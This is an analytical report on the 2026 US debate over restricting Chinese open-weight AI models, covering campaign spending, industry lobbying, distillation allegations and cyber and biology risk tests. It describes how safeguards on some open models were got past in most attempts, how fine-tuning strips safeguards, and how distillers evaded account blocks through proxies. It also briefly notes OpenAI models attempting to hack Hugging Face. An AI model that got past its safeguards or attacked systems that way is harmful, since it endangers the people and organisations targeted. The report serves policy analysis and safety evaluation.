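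The network favours one national framework for AI over separate state laws. By 26 October it had spent $27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on the general election. It spent $8.16 million, nearly a third of the primary money, opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. One of the network's advertisements had little to do with AI safety and attacked him over work that Palantir, his former employer, did for the immigration authorities.

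Meta runs its own super PACs, mainly for state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was putting $65 million into them.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the Public First network to counter Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which supports safety disclosures by AI developers and export controls on chips. Neither network made open weights its main cause, so a vote for one of their candidates is weak evidence of what voters think about access to models.

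The industry's opponents of regulation had much more campaign money than supporters did. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's gift is an exception. Anthropic also spent more on registered lobbying in the second quarter than OpenAI or Nvidia.

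Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The groups' results therefore reflect which candidates they picked in a strong Democratic year, as well as any effect of their money. Counting winners would not isolate that effect, because Leading the Future backed incumbents such as Senator Lindsey Graham and Representative Yvette Clarke, who might have won without its help.

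### Appeals to the public

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Wired reported in May that the group was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. The campaign could increase support for limits on Chinese open-weight models, even though Andreessen Horowitz, one of the network's main backers, opposes bans on open models. In June, a watchdog group called the Midas Project linked Build American AI to several fake accounts, including one that posed as an extreme critic of AI and posted memes promoting violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

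Protesters have occasionally targeted the release of open weights. In September 2023 a small group protested outside Meta's San Francisco office against the release of its Llama models, which they called "irreversible proliferation". When groups such as PauseAI march, they more often demand a halt to the development of more powerful AI, which would affect closed developers at least as much as open ones.

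Pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. People who hold that view might want limits on open models, stricter tests for closed ones, or fewer data centres, and the question doesn't distinguish between these preferences.

A poll on access would first have to explain what an open-weight model is, and the explanation could easily shape the answer. Respondents might agree that nobody should be free to download a model that can help hackers attack a power station. The same people might say no if asked whether the government should stop a small business from running a free model on its own computers. A campaigner could commission either question and report the result as public support for their position.

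## What happened when Washington considered restricting Chinese open-weight models?

In July 2026 the Trump administration discussed several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and most of the technology industry objected. In early December, private American companies could still use the models. The government had instead tightened chip controls and publicly accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Public statements document much of this dispute, but claims about what companies asked for in private come mostly from anonymous sources.

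### Kimi K3 and the options

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Much of the argument therefore took place in the eleven days before anyone could download the model.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot figures reported in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. It uses 104 billion of them, less than 4%, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). This keeps running costs down, but the operator still has to hold the whole model in memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, that takes 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip has. Most businesses would have to run K3 on a cloud provider's machines, so a rule for cloud companies could affect them more than a rule against downloading the model.

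Moonshot acknowledged that K3 did not match the best closed models overall. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, put K3's price at half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. American and British government testers reported on 23 July that K3 was significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models.

Officials had been considering action before K3 appeared. On 15 July Albergotti (2026), in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, wrote that people in Washington had been talking for weeks about a coming White House move. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

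- adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List;
- an advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models;
- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- Commerce Department rules against the models under its powers to protect supply chains.

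Axios attributed the first three to one unnamed source close to the administration and the fourth to another. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July 2026, and officials who put security first had gained influence.

The New York Times reported that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, then spent weeks debating whether to intervene with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The table combines The Decoder's summary of that account, *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, with a longer list of proposals from Just Security.

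| Option | What it would do | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Restrict Americans' dealings with named developers | Public threat by Bessent; unnamed officials |
| Entity List | Require a licence to supply named developers | Public threat by Bessent; unnamed officials |
| Cloud ban | Stop American cloud companies doing business with the developers | Unnamed officials |
| Purchase rules | Limit which models federal agencies may use | Unnamed officials; later, published bills |
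| Emergency declaration | Restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models | Just Security |
| Warning letters and hostile hearings | Press companies to drop the models voluntarily | Just Security |

Most of these measures would have worked poorly against files that anyone can copy. For example, a cloud ban could stop an American provider from selling K3 in partnership with Moonshot, but might not stop a customer from uploading the published weights to a rented machine. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The emergency declaration also had a legal weakness. Courts blocked President Trump's attempt to use the same emergency powers against TikTok in 2020, partly because the statute exempts informational materials, and someone distributing model weights could try the same argument.

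### The reports of private lobbying

The New York Times published two accounts in which OpenAI and Anthropic sought restrictions on Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the Times reported that the White House preferred banning specific models to imposing a blanket ban, and that the two companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

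The Times's account of the White House debate drew on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. Five of them described sanctions, blacklisting and a cloud ban as options. The Decoder attributes the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions, citing national security, to the Times's reporting in general and not to those five, so it is unclear how many of the sources knew of the lobbying first-hand. Some came from the industry and may have worked for competitors. The Times is also suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, as The Decoder disclosed, which is a reason to treat the reporting with care but doesn't make it wrong.

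One of the unnamed sources in Axios's July article claimed more broadly that leading AI labs "or their allies" had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The word "allies" could cover a think tank acting on its own. In the same article, Axios quoted a public post in which David Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Sacks had worked inside the administration and may have seen such requests, but the quoted passage contains no evidence for his accusation.

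OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role, and that progress in Chinese models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. The reply did not address what the company had asked for. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His statement covered only his own involvement, not that of the company's lobbyists.

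The Times reported that Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei had already written that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both accounts could be true, because restrictions include measures short of a ban. For example, Anthropic could have asked for sanctions on Moonshot over distillation without asking for a ban on open weights.

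Public statements from Anthropic and OpenAI show that both companies wanted officials to worry about Chinese models. Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, and Amodei publicly asked for policies to deter the practice. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist" and predicted that the administration would create large regulatory risk around Chinese ones, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. The claim that either company asked in 2026 for a rule against Americans using Chinese models still rests on unnamed sources.

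According to the Times, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to restrict Chinese open-weight models, locking in their own market position. The executives also worked in private, preparing a counter-argument through messages, phone calls and video conferences.

### The letter of 24 July

Startups were the first to publicly oppose the restrictions. In the week of 20 July, nearly 200 of them wrote to President Trump, arguing that a ban on Chinese open models would hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

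Larger companies followed on Friday 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X. It had 25 signatories at first:

| Kind of organisation | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Dell Technologies, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| AI model developers | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection |
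| Business software, security and communications | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| AI applications, model hosting and model comparison | Arena, Hugging Face, Perplexity, Replit |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Nonprofits and advocacy groups | American Innovators Network, The Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
| Mining | Mariana Minerals |

The signatories argued on both economic and security grounds. They said customers of NVIDIA and the other signatories could save money by running small, specialised models for routine work and paying frontier prices only for the hardest problems. They also said open weights would increase competition among model developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies, and would let customers keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

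On security, they argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model. They also said that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because a closed model can be stolen and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

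The prospect of limits on Chinese models prompted the letter, but it never mentions China or Kimi K3. Its arguments about price and control apply equally to Chinese and American models, but a company could sign it without defending K3.

Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Masnick thinks they reconsidered because coverage had come to focus on their absence. Just Security counted 179 signatory companies before Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX joined, and the total later passed 270. Nvidia also started an alliance for open security tools, which grew from a handful of members to more than 230.

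The companies that signed disliked the idea of broad restrictions, but it is unclear from the signatures how many would have opposed a narrower measure, such as blacklisting Moonshot alone.

### Amodei's reply

In a 27 July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei responded to the letter and to accusations that the company wanted to shut out competitors. He described two fears and argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither.

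He was most concerned that an authoritarian government, most probably China's, could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger would not depend on whether China published the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security services. He also feared that people would misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they would pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights from any country could raise these risks.

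He proposed three measures. Chip controls would address China's military potential, because training a leading model takes large amounts of computing power and China makes few advanced chips. Action against industrial-scale distillation would stop Chinese companies from partly making up for that shortage. Mandatory testing would identify models that were dangerous to release, but less capable models made by startups and universities would be exempt.

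Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition in some uses. He also accepted the letter's wording on distillation. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted to settle that question through testing.

### Would his measures amount to a ban?

In Techdirt, Masnick accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* made a milder version of the same claim, that Amodei wanted to regulate the chokepoints that determine how powerful the models can become. The strength of the charge differs for each of the three measures.

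Chip controls would leave already published models available. An American company could keep running Kimi K3, and developers in the United States and Europe could still buy chips and publish weights. But future Chinese models would probably arrive later or be weaker. Because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, American users could lose some of the quality that attracts them to open weights. For Amodei, that loss is a side effect of slowing China down.

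Mandatory testing would affect open and closed developers alike, and a model that passed could stay on the market. But an American law can't easily require Moonshot to test a model before publishing it, as it can Meta. Congress could forbid American companies to host or use models that had not passed. This would effectively ban those models until their developers submitted them for testing, and Amodei had argued that such bans don't stop attackers. If Congress left foreign models alone, the law would miss the Chinese models that started the dispute and burden only American open developers. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective and that China would need to take part. He thought this was possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks.

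The effect of a crackdown on distillation depends on how much open models rely on it. Masnick considers the claims about K3 exaggerated and expects distilled models to lag well behind their teachers. If he is right about K3, stopping covert distillation would remove little of what makes the model good. The American government's account supports his headline better than his own does, since its security agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. If they are right, a successful crackdown would hurt those companies' open models a great deal.

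None of the measures would take an existing open-weight model away from anyone who already had it, unless Congress enforced testing against users. Masnick's charge is strongest as a prediction about future Chinese models. It is weaker for American models, because although testing could delay or block them, their developers would still have access to chips and lawful distillation.

### Why distillation is cheap

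A developer usually trains a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A weak model may fail at a hard problem hundreds of times, using computing power but learning little. A stronger model can supply a worked solution in response to one request, and the weak model can learn from every step.

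In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and another on R1's outputs, using roughly 800,000 examples. The first copy solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and the second solved about 73%.

Distillation does not replace pretraining. Anthropic's February complaint concerned 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek said it pretrained its V3 model. A Chinese developer still has to pay for the pretraining, its own engineers and most of its computing power. Distillation can save it much of the cost of discovering how to solve hard problems, which is what the leading companies compete on.

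Worked reasoning is more useful than bare answers for training another model, so American developers hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning. The American security agencies say that extracting this hidden reasoning is one of the tactics Chinese companies use.

### The allegations and the evidence

The accusations grew more specific during 2026, as the table shows.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Allegation |
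|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| April | White House | Foreign entities, mainly in China | Industrial-scale distillation of American frontier models |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | The largest known distillation attack against the company |
| July | Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser | Moonshot AI | Covert copying of Anthropic's Fable model |
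| September | Three American security agencies | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Billions of tokens taken across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 |

Kratsios made the April accusation in a memorandum, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing information about suspected distillation through an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Similar complaints from the three companies may therefore draw on the same information.

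The most detailed official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that six Chinese companies sent requests to American models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers that hide customers' details. They also described a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that helped the companies evade geographic limits. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switched to another route when an American company blocked one. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reported that the agencies also listed the American models each company had targeted.

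The agencies' summary is better support than a complaint from Anthropic alone, because the agencies have their own sources and accused companies of copying GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. But they wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than Amodei's that an authoritarian state backed them. In the summary, they also linked DeepSeek's distillation to its R1 and V3 models and Alibaba's to its Qwen family, but did not link Moonshot's to Kimi K3.

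The July claim about K3 and Fable is less certain than the general claim about Moonshot. People who spoke to Masnick doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5 for K3, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only shortly before K3 appeared and had switched it off for part of that time after the government's June order. The timing makes it unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3, but it could have contributed a little, since a developer can add distilled examples late in training. Moonshot could also have distilled older Claude models. Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

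### When is distillation wrong?

The officials who made the accusations also defended legitimate distillation. Kratsios wrote that it "plays a vital role" in open innovation, and the security agencies called it a useful research technique.

Masnick rejects the word "theft" because a student model only compares its answers with a teacher's and adjusts. He also found the complaint hypocritical, because Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's writing and had paid a large settlement over a library of pirated books. The hypocrisy would affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it doesn't settle whether using fraudulent accounts to copy a model is acceptable.

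The law partly supports Masnick. American copyright generally protects only works by human authors, so a developer may own little or no copyright in text that its model wrote. The developer has stronger claims for breach of contract, because its terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and for fraud if customers lied about who they were. Those claims are hard to enforce against a company in China that used proxies, which helps explain why American developers turned to the government.

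Axios found that officials were in effect distinguishing small or authorised distillation from industrial-scale copying that involved fraudulent accounts, evasion or violations of a developer's terms. Fraud is a fairly clear test, but a violation of terms is a more troublesome one because the closed developer writes the terms and could prohibit uses that have little to do with copying its model. If officials treated every violation as theft, an American startup that trained an open model on a few thousand of Claude's answers could face the same accusation as Moonshot.

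Technical defences avoid some of these legal problems. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic introduced several in October. It stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out a model's reasoning, kept older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and built a system to detect bulk extraction. Anthropic said these steps had cut extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to customers, a service with a million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to a thousand of them. Anthropic acknowledged that its defences could disrupt legitimate users and reduce its revenue.

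Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene. Anthropic asked other developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures, because copying would otherwise move to whichever service had the weakest protection.

### What the government did

The administration began to retreat within weeks. The Times attributed the change to the outcry from Silicon Valley and reported that officials were now focusing on making American models more competitive. Diplomacy may also have contributed. Semafor reported that Beijing had vowed to retaliate against the threatened sanctions, and industry officials expected no harsh measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit in September. The available reporting doesn't show which mattered more.

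In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework under which developers can submit closed models for a security review before release. It resulted from a 2 June executive order that allows the government up to 30 days for a review. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The White House chose not to publish the framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that officials were handling Chinese models separately, through access and purchasing rules.

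One idea officials considered in 2025 was to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The agencies' September advisory resembled that idea, but its purpose was to warn about distillation and recommend defences against it.

On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models and software built on them. The Senate's defence bill contained a similar ban for the Pentagon that would also cover models other companies had derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning or distillation. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October, when CTB with Zhou Zhou described them. An American software company that built on a Chinese model could lose federal customers under either proposal.

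The government had also put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by then. One of the six companies in the advisory, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), was already on the list. The Commerce Department had added it in January 2025 over its alleged help to the Chinese military. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee reported that Zhipu had since released a model that a federal agency judged the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Anyone could download it, which suggests that a listing would not cut off American access, at least to published weights, although Axios had written that it effectively would.

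The government's firmest step was a rule on chips, which the Commerce Department filed on 16 November and which took effect three days later. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad without importing them. The rule now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends licensing to chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

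Amodei had asked for a crackdown on such workarounds in July, but the timing suggests another cause. Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026), and Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving him. The rule doesn't prevent Americans from using Chinese models, but it could make new ones harder to train. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported that Chinese developers were under pressure from both the rule and American companies' action against distillation.

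Four days after the Commerce Department filed the rule, two House committee chairmen published their joint report on Chinese models. They had begun investigating in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and later added the delivery company DoorDash. The companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

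The chairmen cautioned American companies against the practice, warning that cheap models could become expensive to depend on, since new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They recommended building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. An unnamed source had told Axios in July to expect "slower and more durable" pressure of this kind, with purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public campaigns against companies that used Chinese models.

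## How strong is the safety case for restricting open-weight models?

Tests in 2026 support the safety case's main claim, that open-weight models give anyone who downloads them hacking skills that only closed models had a few months earlier. The tests are less useful to a government deciding whether to ban open-weight models at home, because the most capable ones come from China and people around the world already have copies. There is much less evidence on biological weapons, where supporters of restrictions expect the worst harm.

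### The argument

A developer can't recall published weights, other people can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private machine. If the model can do something dangerous, that ability stays available to anyone who kept a copy. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

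Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by the Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The techniques never got past the safeguards of Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but British testers got a similar result with another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of their hacking tasks.

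Fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that researchers did this through the fine-tuning service that the model's developer sold to customers. Unlike an open-weight developer, a closed developer can respond by screening customers' training examples or withdrawing the service.

Opponents of restrictions mostly accept that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. They dispute whether today's models are dangerous enough for that to matter, which depends on how much the models add to what attackers can already do.

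### Marginal risk in one case

Software companies often publish the fix for a security flaw before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to study the fix and work out what the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could do this for the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power. An attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page.

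The marginal risk of publishing GLM-5.3 is smaller than this result may suggest. Skilled hackers could already do the same work by hand, so the model adds little for an intelligence agency but much more for a criminal who can't afford to hire them. Some closed models were at least as good at hacking, but their developers try to block hacking requests and can close a customer's account. Earlier open-weight models were weaker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 managed a full exploit in a July government test on flaws in Chrome. GLM-5.3 therefore probably did increase the risk from attackers with little money.

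The next open-weight model with the same skill will add much less risk, because GLM-5.3 is already available. A regulator who compared each new model only with the previous one could approve a long series of small increases in risk, a problem Bengio and colleagues warned about.

An attacker would also have to get people to visit the malicious page, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce the risk by delivering its fixes sooner.

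Developers can estimate marginal risk before they release a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, reported a test in which researchers trained the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. The company was judging its own product, but an independent tester could use the same method.

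### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

In July UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The institute tested the models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded novice to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. One of the networks, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. A complete attack on it involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

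UK AISI gave less weight to its results from the simulated networks because it had only a few networks. These also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run company. On the other hand, the testers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, which may have made the lag look slightly longer than it was.

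Two later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The newest result, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), comes from testing both models on three new networks with stronger defences.

| Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag | Tester |
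|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on short tasks | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks; Claude Opus 4.5 on networks | 4 months; just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models on Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, on the new networks | About 4 months to its launch, 5 to publication of its weights | UK AISI |

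Open-weight models trail closed ones by about as much as they did in July, but their skills have grown. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July it could not say whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. By December, one open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

The speed of this change is clearest in Moonshot's own models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model.

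In July 2026 the British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them.

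Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months later. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of the new networks in three of ten runs, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Ten runs are too few to show which is better. The new networks had real-time antivirus software and patched machines, which partly answers the complaint that earlier tests were too easy. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) puts the cost of each successful K3.1 Pro attack at about $42.

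The damage these skills have caused is harder to gauge. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his earlier view that little had visibly changed more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3. He had concluded that even if Mythos had been released with open weights in April, it would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. By 30 October, after a month in which researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical software flaws, he largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it".

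Neither the quiet month nor the busy one settles the question, because attackers rarely reveal which tools they used and defenders could have found many of the flaws with closed models.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

NVIDIA and the other signatories of the July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. In an example from the same week, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI models that tried to hack into the company, according to The Decoder.

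Closed models can also help defenders. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But a gated programme helps only the defenders the developer selects, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software or a hospital's small IT department may never be invited. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run.

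Attackers and defenders with equal access to a model still don't get equal results. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find and fix many and then get users to install the fixes. In the Firefox experiment, the attack succeeded because of the delay before installation. A company that updates its software automatically within hours may gain more from a capable open-weight model than it loses, but a factory that runs ten-year-old equipment probably won't.

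Amodei thinks the imbalance will be much worse in biology. In his July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly use widely available materials to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. He said defence would take years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed Covid-19 vaccines.

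He is right about the difference in speed. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but people must test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine while the disease spreads. Giving defenders the same model would shorten only some of that work. His argument also depends on a model being able to help an attacker that much, which he presented as a worry about future models.

### The evidence on biology

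AI models do very well on written biology tests. UK AISI reports that they now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. In April 2026 SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off. The model beat every human expert's score on tests of specialist knowledge. It also did well on longer tasks it carried out as an agent, but SecureBio considered those results less conclusive.

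GPT-5.5 is a closed model, and open-weight models may not trail closed models by the same amount in biology as in hacking. UK AISI puts the lag for AI in general at four to eight months. If that also held for biology, open-weight models would reach GPT-5.5's level between about August and December 2026.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Novices have gained much less from AI in the laboratory than on written tasks, mainly because they struggle with the equipment and don't notice when a model is wrong. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how benchmark results translate into real-world risk.

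Safeguards also vary widely. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models from ten developers with dangerous biological requests. The gap between the most and least cautious models was more than 90 percentage points. A model should refuse some of these requests from the general public but answer them for a verified researcher. A closed developer can make that distinction by checking who its customers are, but an open-weight developer has to choose one level of access for everyone.

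The case for precaution is stronger in biology than in hacking because the possible harm is greater and harder to repair, but the evidence of present danger is weaker.

### Open inspection and the failures of closed models

Supporters of open models often borrow from open-source software the argument that many people looking at a product will find its faults. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that this argument doesn't fully apply to AI models. When a programmer finds a bug in open-source code, the project can correct the faulty lines and users can install the new version. A researcher can't read a fault directly from the billions of numbers that make up a model. Even if the developer corrects the fault, people who want the dangerous version can keep it.

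Researchers still benefit from being able to inspect a model's weights. UK AISI says some of its own safety work requires it. What researchers learn from a published model can also make later models safer, including closed ones. This supports keeping some capable models open, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones, because a developer could give those weights to selected researchers under contract.

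The signatories of the July letter pointed out that closed models can fail too. Computer Weekly reports that the British institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a method that worked on nearly any request rose from minutes to several hours.

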